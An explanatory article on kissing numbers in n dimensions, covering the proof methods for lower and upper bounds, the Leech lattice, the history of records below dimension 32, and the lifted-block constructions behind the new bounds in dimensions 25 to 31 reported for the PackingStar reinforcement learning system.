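# PackingStar's new kissing number bounds, dimension by dimension

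## What a kissing number is and what proves a lower bound

The kissing number in n dimensions, written K(n), is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch one central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Mathematicians know the exact value in only six dimensions. In the others they have a lower bound, the number of spheres in an explicit arrangement, and an upper bound, a number that provably no arrangement can exceed. In November 2025 a team from Peking University, the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science and Fudan University announced higher lower bounds in dimensions 25 to 31. *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes PackingStar, the reinforcement learning system (software that improves by trial and reward) the team used to find them.

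In two dimensions the spheres are circles, and the kissing number is six. Six equal coins fit around a seventh, all touching it. When two neighbouring outer coins touch each other, their centres and the centre of the middle coin form an equilateral triangle. Neighbours are therefore at least 60 degrees apart as seen from the middle coin, and a full turn has room for only six such angles.

The problem is harder for balls. Twelve fit around a central one with gaps left over, and it is not obvious whether the gaps could be combined to make room for a thirteenth. Isaac Newton and the astronomer David Gregory reportedly argued about this in 1694, Newton for 12 and Gregory for 13, though Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover New Way for Spheres to ‘Kiss’* cautions that their conversation is poorly documented and the story may be apocryphal. Newton's number was right, but nobody proved it until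 Kurt Schütte and Bartel van der Waerden did in 1953 (Pfender and Ziegler, *Kissing Numbers, Sphere Packings, and Some Unexpected Proofs*, 2004).

### From touching spheres to unit vectors

Pictures give out after three dimensions, so mathematicians restate the problem in coordinates. Let every sphere have radius 1 and put the central one at the origin. A sphere that touches it has its centre at distance 2, so that centre is 2x for some vector x of length 1, and x itself is the point of contact. Take a second touching sphere with centre 2y. The two outer spheres do not overlap exactly when their centres are at least 2 apart, which means that x and y are at least 1 apart. For unit vectors

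|x − y|² = 2 − 2(x·y),

where x·y is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The right-hand side is at least 1 exactly when x·y ≤ 1/2. The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine of 60 degrees is 1/2, so this is the coin condition again. Equality means that the two outer spheres touch each other.

K(n) is therefore the largest number of unit vectors with n coordinates such that any two have cosine at most 1/2. We call such a set an arrangement (the usual term in papers is "configuration"). Replacing 1/2 by a smaller number α forces the vectors further apart and gives the generalized kissing number K(n, α).

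A valid arrangement is enough to prove a lower bound. In three dimensions, take the twelve vectors with two entries equal to ±1 and one equal to 0, such as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). Each has squared length 2, so the condition that inner products be at most 1/2 after scaling to length 1 means they can be at most 1 before scaling. If two different vectors have their zeros in different places, they share one nonzero position and their inner product is 1 or −1. If their zeros are in the same place, at least one sign differs and the inner product is 0 or −2. So K(3) ≥ 12. The same construction in n dimensions gives 2n(n − 1) vectors, which is 24 in dimension 4 and 40 in dimension 5, both still the best known. In dimension 6 it gives 60, but a different arrangement has 72.

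Checking a large arrangement takes a computer, because 200,000 vectors form about 20 billion pairs, but the arithmetic is no harder than for a small one. In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scale their vectors to the same squared length q and require every inner product to be at most q/2. When the coordinates are whole numbers, this check has no rounding error. When the coordinates come from a numerical search, the check must also bound the error, as Takhanov and Yun (2026) do in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* for rotations that their software found only approximately. Some arrangements have enough structure for a short proof by cases, and the computer is then a second check.

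The test is the same however the vectors were found, whether by a neural network or from a theorem about lattices. It proves only a lower bound, because a list that passes may still have room for another sphere.

### The table of cosines

Rotating an arrangement changes every coordinate and no cosine. It is often easier to forget the coordinates and keep only the table of all pairwise cosines, called the Gram matrix. For the six coins, with contact points at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees, the table is:

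| | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0°** | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| **60°** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| **120°** | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| **180°** | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| **240°** | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **300°** | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Not every table of numbers below 1/2 comes from real vectors. For example, three vectors cannot all have cosine −1 with one another, because each would have to point directly away from both others. Requiring the table to be positive semidefinite rules this out. Positive semidefinite means that if you multiply each entry by the weights of its row and column and add up the results, the total is never negative, whatever weights you choose. For real vectors, the total is the squared length of their weighted sum, so it cannot be negative. In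 the impossible example, setting every weight to 1 gives a total of 3 − 6 = −3.

The table's rank, the number of rows needed to produce all the others by adding and scaling, is the number of dimensions the arrangement needs. In the hexagon's table, the third row is the second minus the first, and the last three rows are the first three with their signs reversed. The first two rows therefore produce all the others, so the rank is 2 and the arrangement fits in a plane. Without a limit on rank, the problem would be trivial, because a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere can describe any number of mutually perpendicular vectors, each needing its own dimension.

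Suppose a real symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite, has rank at most n, and has ones on the diagonal and no other entry above 1/2. Then its entries are the inner products of unit vectors that form a kissing arrangement in n dimensions, and the matrix determines that arrangement up to rotation and reflection. Ma and colleagues use this fact in PackingStar, which builds the matrix first and then recovers the vectors from it.

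### Why upper bounds need another kind of proof

To prove that K(3) is less than 13, one must rule out every way of placing thirteen balls, and there are infinitely many. In *Conic optimization for extremal geometry*, Vallentin (2025) writes the existence of thirteen such balls as a single statement about 39 real unknowns. A theorem of Alfred Tarski guarantees that an algorithm can decide any statement of that type, but running such an algorithm on this statement is far beyond present computers.

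The method that works best goes back to Philippe Delsarte in the early 1970s. It examines no arrangement at all, and in the plane it fits in a paragraph. Consider the function

g(θ) = 3 + 6 cos θ + 5 cos 2θ + 3 cos 3θ + cos 4θ.

The function g equals 18 at θ = 0 and is never positive between 60 and 180 degrees. Suppose N points lie on a circle with no two closer than 60 degrees, and let S be the sum of g over all ordered pairs, including each point paired with itself. The N self-pairs contribute 18N and the other pairs contribute at most zero, so S ≤ 18N. The constant 3 in g contributes 3N² to S. Each cosine term contributes at least zero, because the sum of cos kθ over all pairs is the squared length of the vector obtained by multiplying each point's angle by k and adding the resulting unit vectors. Hence 3N² ≤ S ≤ 18N, so N is at most 6.

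In n dimensions, certain polynomials in the cosine, called Gegenbauer polynomials, replace cos kθ, and the rest of the argument stands. The bound is the function's value at angle zero divided by its constant term. The difficulty is choosing the function. For the bound to match an arrangement exactly, the function has to be zero at every angle between two points in the arrangement, as g is at 60, 120 and 180 degrees. In dimensions 8 and 24, the obvious polynomial with the right zeros works. Andrew Odlyzko and Neil Sloane, and independently Vladimir Levenshtein, settled both dimensions this way in 1979. In dimension 4, no choice of function gets below 25, and Oleg Musin had to modify the method to reach 24, a result he announced in 2003. According to Vallentin, most of the improvements since then come from semidefinite programming, a form of computer optimization over positive semidefinite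 matrices. Here it constrains triples of points as well as pairs. The solver's output is approximate, so a rigorous bound also requires rounding it to exact numbers that still satisfy every constraint.

### The Leech lattice

The optimal arrangement in dimension 24 comes from the Leech lattice, which John Leech published in 1967. A lattice is a regular grid of points, closed under addition and subtraction, and the nonzero points nearest the origin are a natural candidate for a kissing arrangement. The Leech lattice has 196,560 such points. The record arrangements in dimensions 25 to 31 start from these points and lift some of them into the extra dimensions.

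To write them down one needs the Golay code, a set of 4,096 strings of 24 zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least eight places. Exactly 759 of the strings contain eight ones. With whole-number coordinates the shortest vectors then fall into three families:

| Entries | How many | Count |
|---|---|---|
| two entries ±4, the rest 0 | 276 pairs of positions × 4 sign choices | 1,104 |
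| eight entries ±2 where a string with eight ones has its ones, the rest 0, with an even number of minus signs | 759 strings × 128 sign choices | 97,152 |
| one entry −3 and twenty-three entries 1, with all signs reversed where a chosen string has ones | 24 positions × 4,096 strings | 98,304 |

Every vector has squared length 32 (16 + 16, 8·4, or 9 + 23), so two distinct vectors may have an inner product of at most 16. The code keeps inner products within that limit. If two distinct vectors of the second family have their nonzero entries in the same eight places, they differ in at least two signs, because each has an even number of minus signs. Their product is therefore at most 6·4 − 2·4 = 16. In the third family, two vectors with the ±3 in the same place come from strings that differ in d ≥ 8 positions. If the strings agree at the ±3, the product is 32 − 2d, which is at most 16. If they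 differ there, the product is even lower.

The only cosines between different Leech vectors are −1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and 0. An arrangement like this one, in which every cosine is a fraction of whole numbers, is called rational. Only the cosines matter, so the hexagon is rational even though its corners have coordinates involving √3. In three dimensions, the vectors with two entries ±1 give a rational arrangement of twelve balls around a thirteenth. The corners of a regular icosahedron also give twelve, but that arrangement is not rational because its cosines include 1/√5. Cohn and Li (2024), in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*, used irrational cosines to beat slices of the Leech lattice in dimensions 19 to 21. In dimension 13, PackingStar's arrangement is a record only among rational ones.

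An arrangement is antipodal if it contains the opposite of every vector in it. The Leech vectors form 98,280 opposite pairs, and the hexagon forms three. Optimal or record arrangements don't have to be antipodal. The best known arrangement in dimension 12 has 841 vectors, an odd number, so at least one vector has no opposite in it.

### Known values and the record table

The kissing number is known exactly only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, where it is 2, 6, 12, 24, 240 and 196,560, respectively. Kamenetsky (2026) still gave the same list of dimensions in November 2026, in *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61*. In every other dimension, there is a gap between the best known lower and upper bounds. The table shows the size of this gap in four dimensions, with bounds from the updated version of Cohn and Li's paper.

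| Open dimension | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 44 | 4 |
| 12 | 841 | 1,355 | 514 |
| 17 | 5,730 | 10,978 | 5,248 |
| 23 | 93,150 | 122,351 | 29,201 |

Dimension 5 is the lowest dimension in which the kissing number is unknown. According to the online survey page *Kissing number in dimension 5*, the lower bound of 40 is implicit in an 1873 paper, and the upper bound has fallen from 48 to 44 since 1963. Most specialists believe the answer is 40. In dimension 17, the upper bound is nearly twice the lower bound of 5,730. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians consider this upper bound a gross overestimate, but the true value could still be well above 5,730.

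People measure new results against *Table of kissing number bounds* (Cohn, 2024), a public list kept by the MIT mathematician Henry Cohn. It gives the best known lower and upper bounds for dimensions 1 to 48, and Vallentin refers readers to it for the most up-to-date records. Kamenetsky notes that published tables have traditionally stopped at 48 because a lattice in that dimension gives a strong arrangement of 52,416,000 vectors, and the next comparably good construction is in dimension 64.

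## The records below dimension 32 from 1971 to 2025

Cohn updates the record table when new bounds are found, so the current version no longer shows the records from before PackingStar. Ma and colleagues listed the lower bounds as of November 2025. The table below adds who set each one and when, mostly from the references in Cohn and Li.

| Dimension | Lower bound, November 2025 | Set by |
|---|---|---|
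| 1 | 2 | classical |
| 2 | 6 | classical |
| 3 | 12 | classical |
| 4 | 24 | classical |
| 5 | 40 | Korkine and Zolotareff, 1873 |
| 6 | 72 | Korkine and Zolotareff, 1873 |
| 7 | 126 | Korkine and Zolotareff, 1873 |
| 8 | 240 | Korkine and Zolotareff, 1873 |
| 9 | 306 | Leech and Sloane, 1971 |
| 10 | 510 | Ganzhinov, 2022 |
| 11 | 593 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |
| 12 | 840 | Leech and Sloane, 1971 |
| 13 | 1,154 | Zinoviev and Ericson, 1999 |
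| 14 | 1,932 | Ganzhinov, 2022 |
| 15 | 2,564 | Leech and Sloane, 1971 |
| 16 | 4,320 | Barnes and Wall, 1959 |
| 17 | 5,730 | Cohn and Li, 2024 |
| 18 | 7,654 | Cohn and Li, 2024 |
| 19 | 11,692 | Cohn and Li, 2024 |
| 20 | 19,448 | Cohn and Li, 2024 |
| 21 | 29,768 | Cohn and Li, 2024 |
| 22 | 49,896 | Leech, 1967 |
| 23 | 93,150 | Leech, 1967 |
| 24 | 196,560 | Leech, 1967 |
| 25 | 197,048 | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 |
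| 26 | 198,512 | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 |
| 27 | 199,976 | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 |
| 28 | 204,368 | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 |
| 29 | 208,272 | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 |
| 30 | 219,984 | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 |
| 31 | 232,874 | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 |

Fifteen of these bounds date from 1971 or earlier, and six of those are the exact kissing numbers. The other sixteen bounds date from 1999 or later.

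### Slices of the Leech lattice and codes

Leech's 1967 paper set the record in dimension 24 and, by taking slices of the Leech lattice, in dimensions 17 to 23. For example, the shortest vectors of the lattice that are perpendicular to one chosen shortest vector lie in a 23-dimensional space. Removing the other vectors doesn't change the cosines between these, so they still form a valid arrangement.

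The three families of Leech vectors make it easy to count those perpendicular to a fixed vector. Let the fixed vector be (4, 4, 0, …, 0). A vector is perpendicular to it exactly when its first two entries sum to zero.

- In the family with two entries ±4, 924 vectors have zeros in both places and 2 have a 4 and a −4 there, which makes 926.
- In the family with eight entries ±2, 330 of the 759 strings have no one in either place, and all 128 sign choices work. Another 77 strings have ones in both places, and half the sign choices work. That makes 42,240 + 4,928 = 47,168.
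- In the family with one entry ±3, the 3 must sit in one of the other 22 places and the string must differ in its first two places, as half of the 4,096 strings do. That makes 22 × 2,048 = 45,056.

The total is 93,150, still the best known in dimension 23. Keeping only the vectors that are also perpendicular to (4, 0, 4, 0, …, 0) leaves 49,896 in dimension 22. The configuration in dimension 21 consists of the vectors with zeros in the first three places. The third family drops out because its entries are never zero, and the other two contribute 840 + 210 × 128 = 27,720. Leech continued down to dimension 17, where the count is 5,346.

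In dimensions 9 to 15, lattices do less well. The best known lattice in dimension 12 gives 756 spheres. Leech and Sloane reached 840 without a lattice, using error-correcting codes, which are sets of binary strings, such as the Golay code. Their construction starts with strings of length n that have four ones each, with any two strings sharing at most two ones. Each string gives 16 vectors, one for each way of replacing its ones with +1 or −1. The construction also includes the 2n vectors that have a single nonzero entry, ±2.

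Every vector has squared length 4, so the inner product of two different vectors must be at most 2. Vectors from different strings overlap in at most two places, so their inner product is at most 2. Vectors from the same string differ in at least one sign, so their inner product is at most 3 − 1 = 2. A vector whose only nonzero entry is ±2 overlaps a vector from a string in at most one ±1 entry, so their inner product is also at most 2. The arrangement has 2n + 16A vectors, where A is the number of strings.

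| Dimension | Strings | Spheres |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 306 |
| 10 | 30 | 500 |
| 11 | 35 | 582 |
| 12 | 51 | 840 |

The bounds for dimensions 9 and 12 still stood in November 2025. Leech and Sloane also reached 1,130 in dimension 13 and 2,564 in dimension 15. They published a short paper on packings in dimensions 9 to 15 in 1970, a year before the longer paper to which people usually date these results. OEIS, an online encyclopedia of whole-number sequences, lists the shorter paper among its references.

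### Stacked lattices, adjusted spheres and lifted blocks

The next records, all since replaced, came from laminated lattices, which John Conway and Sloane studied in 1982. A laminated lattice is built by stacking copies of a lattice in layers, as close together as possible. When copies of the Leech lattice are stacked this way, the central sphere touches 196,560 spheres in its own layer and 48 in each of the layers above and below, for a total of 196,656 in dimension 25. Further stacking gave the records up to dimension 31.

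Seventeen years later, Victor Zinoviev and Thomas Ericson raised the lower bound from 1,130 to 1,154 in dimension 13 and from 1,582 to 1,606 in dimension 14. According to Ma and colleagues, slightly shifting some of the 1,130 spheres in dimension 13 makes room for 24 more, but the arrangement's cosines are then no longer all rational.

Cohn, Jiao, Kumar and Torquato (2011) studied jamming, the question of whether the spheres in an arrangement can move at all without overlapping. They point out that one natural way to improve a packing is to deform it until a gap opens. They found that the laminated arrangements in dimensions 25 to 31 are not jammed. They then found larger arrangements in these dimensions by lifting blocks of 480 Leech vectors into the extra dimensions, which raised the record in dimension 25 from 196,656 to 197,040.

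In 2016 Kenz Kallal, Tomoka Kan and Eric Wang kept this construction and searched by computer for a bigger block, finding one with 488 vectors. The bigger block added 8 spheres in dimension 25 and about 2,000 in dimension 31, where the construction uses many blocks.

### Ganzhinov's symmetric arrangements

For more than twenty years after Zinoviev and Ericson, nothing moved below dimension 16. Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral student at Aalto University in Finland, ended this in 2022 with three records at once:

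| Dimension | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 510 | 2.0% |
| 11 | 582 | 592 | 1.7% |
| 14 | 1,606 | 1,932 | 20.3% |

In *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*, a news item from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), Ganzhinov explains that he shrank the problem by looking only at highly symmetric arrangements. Applying every element of a finite group of rotations and reflections to a single vector produces a set of vectors called an orbit. For example, applying the six rotations by multiples of 60 degrees to one point on a circle produces the hexagon of coins.

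This helps in two ways. A search over groups and starting vectors has far fewer unknowns than a search over the positions of 1,932 separate spheres. Checking is also cheaper. The symmetries preserve cosines, so every vector in an orbit has the same list of cosines with the others, and testing one vector against the rest settles the whole orbit. The method cannot find an arrangement with little symmetry, however good it is. Ganzhinov himself considered the bound in dimension 11 weak and expected it to go well beyond 600. (It reached 604 in 2026.)

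### Cohn and Li's sign changes

Leech's bounds in dimensions 17 to 21 lasted until 2024. Quanta Magazine traces the improvement to a 2022 idea that begins with a seemingly cosmetic change.

The slice in dimension 21 has 840 vectors of one kind and 26,880 of another. Cohn and Li halve all the coordinates, so that the first kind has two entries ±2 and the second has eight entries ±1. The squared length is now 8, and inner products can be at most 4. Vectors of the second kind have an even number of minus signs, which Cohn and Li change to an odd number. The new arrangement has the same number of vectors and is valid for the same reason as before, because two different sign choices on the same eight places still differ in at least two signs.

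The odd version, however, has room for more spheres. One candidate is the vector whose n entries all equal √(8/n). Its inner product with a vector of the second kind is √(8/n) times the sum of eight signs. In the even version the eight signs can all be plus, and in dimension 21 the product is then 8 × 0.617 = 4.94, which is too large. In the odd version at least one sign is minus, so the sum is at most 7 − 1 = 6 and the product is at most 3.70. The new vector therefore fits, and adding it is enough to beat Leech by one sphere in dimensions 19, 20 and 21.

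Many more vectors can then be added, because they can have minus signs too, as long as each has an even number of them on every set of eight places that the second kind of vector uses. Two such vectors whose signs differ in d places have inner product 8 − 16d/n, which is at most 4 when d is at least n/4. The added vectors therefore need sign patterns that differ pairwise in at least a quarter of their places. The Golay code gives 2,048 such patterns in dimension 21, 2,048 in dimension 20 and 1,024 in dimension 19, which are exactly the increases in the lower bounds.

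| Dimension | Leech, 1967 | Cohn and Li, 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5,346 | 5,730 | 384 |
| 18 | 7,398 | 7,654 | 256 |
| 19 | 10,668 | 11,692 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 17,400 | 19,448 | 2,048 |
| 21 | 27,720 | 29,768 | 2,048 |

In dimensions 17 and 18 this recipe starts with too few vectors, 4,384 and 6,500. Cohn and Li instead begin with an odd version of the 4,320-sphere arrangement in dimension 16 and extend it to 5,346 vectors in dimension 17, matching Leech's count. The gaps in Leech's arrangement can be listed by computer, and none is large enough for another sphere. The odd arrangement has 2,048 gaps that are large enough, in two groups of 1,024, but many are too close together to fill at the same time. Cohn and Li proved that each group can take at most 192 spheres and that both groups can reach this maximum together, which gives the 384 additions. In dimension 18 other spheres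 block more of the gaps, leaving 256 additions.

The proof needs no computer, and the authors state that artificial intelligence played no part in the discovery. They do not think the new arrangements are optimal, least of all the one in dimension 18. They value the result because it proves that Leech's slices were not the best possible. They tried to extend the idea to dimension 22 but did not succeed.

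### One more sphere in dimension 11

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and an automatic scorer selects which versions to keep. One of its results was an arrangement of 593 spheres in dimension 11, one more than Ganzhinov's 592.

Press coverage that autumn instead presented Ganzhinov as the winner. Popular Science titled its article *Human outsmarts Google DeepMind AI, solving centuries-old ‘kissing problem’*, and HIIT's headline also described him as "besting AI". He had certainly done more than AlphaEvolve, which had not improved on his records in dimensions 10 and 14. But his work dates from 2022, and in dimension 11, where the two can be compared directly, AlphaEvolve was ahead. His thesis advisor, Patric Östergård, conceded this in the HIIT article, saying that the game might still turn in Ganzhinov's favour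 there.

### How many advances in fifty years?

Publicity for PackingStar in February 2026 included a count of earlier advances. Wang (2026), *人工智能助力 中国团队攻克经典数学难题* ("AI helps a Chinese team crack a classic mathematics problem"), in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, says that the field had seen only seven substantive advances in the past 50 years and that their methods were hard to reuse. Simon Wang's slide presentation *Kissing Number & PackingStar*, which draws on a Peking University video, puts the count at "only about 7 advances" and adds that each used a completely different mathematical method. Neither source lists the seven.

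For lower bounds below dimension 32, counting each work once, the list after 1971 is:

| Year | Work | Dimensions raised |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Conway and Sloane | 25–31 |
| 1999 | Zinoviev and Ericson | 13, 14 |
| 2011 | Cohn and colleagues | 25–31 |
| 2016 | Kallal, Kan and Wang | 25–31 |
| 2022 | Ganzhinov | 10, 11, 14 |
| 2024 | Cohn and Li | 17–21 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 11 |

That makes seven, but they may not be the same seven the team counted. The historical summary in Ma and colleagues' preprint yields only six, because it omits the 1982 records. Including Leech and Sloane's 1971 paper, which the summary cites as work of "the past half-century", brings the total back to seven. The list above may also be incomplete, because tables of current bounds omit records that have since been beaten. The 1982 records are missing from them for this reason, and other short-lived records from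 the 1970s to the 1990s could be too.

The number of advances depends heavily on what one counts. Cohn and Li's paper counts once in the list, although it improved five dimensions by two different constructions. If each improvement in each dimension counts separately, the seven works made 32 improvements across 16 dimensions. Since the claim is about substantive advances, one could instead require a gain of at least 1 percent in some dimension, which would exclude AlphaEvolve's extra sphere and the 2016 paper. But that standard is awkward for PackingStar, which meets it only in dimension 31, with a gain of 2.4 percent. Its gains in dimensions 25 to 30 are all below 1 percent.

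Wang's sentence is also about the whole field, including upper bounds and all dimensions. Read that way, seven is too low. *On kissing numbers in dimensions 32 to 128* (Edel, Rains and Sloane, 1998) would raise the count to eight from lower bounds alone. The exact solutions in dimensions 8 and 24 (1979) and dimension 4 (2003) surely count as substantive, and so do at least some of the improved upper bounds.

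However the advances are counted, some of them built on earlier constructions, so the slides are wrong to say that every advance used a completely different method. The 2016 paper used the 2011 construction with larger blocks. Zinoviev and Ericson adjusted an arrangement from 1971, and Cohn and Li changed signs in arrangements from 1967. PackingStar's records in dimensions 25 to 31 also start from the 2011 construction.

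Of the seven advances in fifty years, only two came before 2000, and three came between 2022 and 2025. Progress on lower bounds was already speeding up when PackingStar's preprint appeared, mostly through people working without AI.

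## How arrangements in dimensions 25 to 31 were built from the Leech lattice

The laminated arrangements of 1982 had only slightly more spheres than the Leech arrangement, even in dimension 31, where the difference was 6,132. In *Rigidity of spherical codes* (2011), Cohn, Jiao and colleagues found it difficult to believe that such small increases were the best possible.

Most spheres in the 25-dimensional arrangement can move individually while all the others stay fixed. In the whole-number coordinates of the Leech lattice, each of the 96 extra vectors has an entry of ±4 in one of the first 24 coordinates and another in the 25th. Two spheres touch when the inner product of their vectors is 16. An extra vector can have this inner product only with the 1,104 Leech vectors that have two entries of ±4. Its inner products with vectors in the other two families are at most 4 × 2 = 8 and 4 × 3 =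 12. The other 195,456 of the 196,560 Leech spheres therefore touch none of the new ones. Any one of them can move out of the 24-dimensional layer, because tilting it only brings its cosines with the rest of the layer closer to zero.

The first improvement in the 2011 paper kept the whole Leech layer and found better places for the extra spheres. If the shortest Leech vectors have squared length 4, the next shortest have squared length 6. Let w be one of these longer vectors, scaled to length 1. The vectors (√(2/3)·w, √(1/3)) and (√(2/3)·w, −√(1/3)) in dimension 25 have cosine at most 1/2 with every sphere in the layer. The new spheres also don't overlap one another if the chosen w's have pairwise cosine at most 1/6. A computer search found 70 suitable w's, which give 140 extra spheres and a total of 196,700. Cohn and colleagues did much better when they no longer kept the whole layer.

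### Lifting one block in dimension 25

A block is a set S of shortest Leech vectors with pairwise cosine at most 1/4. Lifting removes each vector u in the block from the layer and puts in two tilted copies,

(√(2/3)·u, √(1/3)) and (√(2/3)·u, −√(1/3)).

Both have squared length 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. One sphere goes and two come in, so the total rises by the size of the block. The new arrangement is valid if no cosine exceeds 1/2:

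- Two untouched Leech vectors have cosine at most 1/2, as before.
- A lifted vector and an untouched one have cosine at most √(2/3) × 1/2 = 1/√6, about 0.408.
- The two copies of the same u have cosine 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.
- Copies of different vectors on the same side of the layer have cosine at most 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2.
- Copies of different vectors on opposite sides have cosine at most 1/6 − 1/3 = −1/6.

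The condition on the block is needed because copies on the same side all lean towards the same pole, which brings them closer together. Two Leech vectors with cosine 1/2 would end up with cosine 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/3, and their spheres would overlap. In the other cases, the spheres are farther apart than they need to be, so in dimension 25 any height from 1/2 to √(1/3) works. Takhanov and Yun used this freedom in 2026.

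This proves that K(25) ≥ 196,560 + |S|, where |S| is the number of vectors in the block. The remaining problem is to find a large block.

To build a small block, we can divide the 24 coordinate places into 12 pairs and, for each pair, take the four vectors with ±4 in both places and zeros elsewhere. Any two of these 48 vectors are perpendicular or opposite, so they form a block. Lifting this block gives 196,608 spheres, fewer than the laminated record. A block needs more than 96 vectors to beat that record.

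Cohn and colleagues construct a block of 288 without a computer. They start from the Nordstrom–Robinson code, a set of 256 strings of 16 zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least six places. Each string becomes a vector with 16 entries of ±1/4, where the zeros and ones determine the signs. Two such vectors agree in at most ten places and differ in at least six, so their cosine is at most (10 − 6)/16 = 1/4. The 32 vectors with a single nonzero entry of ±1 can be added, since they have cosine ±1/4 with the first 256 and cosine 0 or −1 with one another. The Leech arrangement contains a copy of this 288-vector set, and lifting it gives 196,848 spheres.

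The 2011 record of 197,040 in dimension 25 uses an antipodal block of 480 vectors found by computer search. The paper that set this record also uses Delsarte's method to show that no block can have more than 850 vectors, so lifting a single block cannot give a lower bound above 197,410 in that dimension.

### Pairs and triangles of directions

With only one extra dimension, a lifted vector can lean up or down. With k extra dimensions it can lean in any direction t, where t is a unit vector in the extra dimensions. The copies are then

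(√(2/3)·u, √(1/3)·t).

The construction can now use several blocks. Each block S_i gets its own set of directions T_i, and each vector in S_i has one copy tilted in each direction in T_i. No two blocks may share a vector. All the directions together must form a kissing arrangement in k dimensions, so any two different directions have cosine at most 1/2. Two different directions in the same T_i must have cosine at most −1/2, which means they are at least 120 degrees apart.

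The last condition limits T_i to at most three directions. If m unit vectors have pairwise cosine at most −1/2, their sum has squared length at most m − m(m − 1)/2. This bound is negative for m = 4, which is impossible, and zero for m = 3. Three directions must therefore sum to zero, which makes them the corners of an equilateral triangle centered at the origin. Two directions can be an opposite pair.

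The cosines that involve a lifted vector are:

| Two vectors | Largest possible cosine |
|---|---|
| same block, same t, different u | 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2 |
| same block, same u, different t | 2/3 − 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2 |
| same block, both different | 2/3 × 1/4 − 1/3 × 1/2 = 0 |
| different blocks | 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2 |
| one lifted, one untouched | √(2/3) × 1/2 = 1/√6 ≈ 0.408 |

Spheres in different blocks differ in both Leech vector and direction, so each contributes a cosine of at most 1/2. Lifted spheres never touch unlifted ones, which later made it possible to rotate the whole lifted part slightly.

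Lifting removes |S_i| vectors for each block and adds |T_i|·|S_i|. The total is

196,560 + Σ(|T_i| − 1)·|S_i|.

Lifting a block along a pair doubles its number of vectors, and lifting it along a triangle triples it. In dimension 26, for example, six directions form a hexagon, which splits into two triangles. Lifting one block of 480 vectors along each triangle replaces 960 vectors with 2,880, a gain of 1,920, for a total of 198,480.

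Using four copies of each vector would add fewer spheres than using three. Yang and colleagues prove that replacing each vector by r copies at the same height requires a block with cosines of at most 1/(r + 1). The limit is 1/3 for two copies and 1/4 for three, but both limits allow the same blocks because no two Leech vectors have a cosine between 1/4 and 1/2. For four copies the limit is 1/5, so no two vectors in the block can have a positive cosine. At most 48 vectors in 24 dimensions can meet that condition, so four copies would gain at most 3 × 48 = 144 spheres per block, while replacing each vector in a block of 480 by a triangle of three gains 960.

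Takhanov and Yun also include auxiliary spheres in the construction, with centres that lie wholly in the extra dimensions. Such a vector (0, w) is perpendicular to the whole Leech layer. Its cosine with a lifted vector is √(1/3) times the cosine between w and t, so w must be at least 30 degrees from every direction t in use. The auxiliary vectors must also form a kissing arrangement among themselves, and their number is added to the total. Dimension 25 has no room for any because the only two directions are already in use. In dimension 26, the six directions halfway between the corners of the hexagon are exactly 30 degrees from the nearest corners, so six auxiliary spheres fit. Neither the 2011 construction nor its 2016 successor included them.

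### How many blocks each dimension can use

The multiplier is the number of blocks' worth of spheres that lifting gains. It depends only on how the directions split into triangles and pairs:

| Dimension | Directions | Triangles | Pairs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 26 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 27 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 28 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| 29 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| 30 | 72 | 24 | 0 | 48 |
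| 31 | 126 | 24 | 27 | 75 |

With two, four or six extra dimensions, the arrangement of directions has a symmetry that rotates every vector by 120 degrees. Each direction forms a triangle with its two images, so the whole arrangement splits into triangles. This cannot work with three, five or seven extra dimensions, because a rotation in an odd number of dimensions always leaves an axis fixed. In those cases, Cohn and colleagues split a slice one dimension lower into triangles and divided the remaining directions into opposite pairs.

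This was convenient but inefficient, because a triangle adds two blocks using three directions, while a pair adds only one using two. Grouping as many directions as possible into triangles would give multipliers of 8 in dimension 27, 26 in dimension 29 and 84 in dimension 31. PackingStar later reached the multipliers for dimensions 29 and 31.

The multiplier of 8 in dimension 27 can be checked by hand. Before scaling, the 12 directions each have two entries ±1 and one entry 0. One triangle is (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1). Reversing the signs in two of the three coordinates gives another triangle, and there are three ways to do this. The resulting four triangles use each of the 12 directions exactly once. Yang and colleagues used a four-triangle arrangement in 2026, but the papers of 2011 and 2016 did not. With the blocks available in 2016, such an arrangement would have given 200,464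 spheres, more than the 200,044 that PackingStar reached nine years later.

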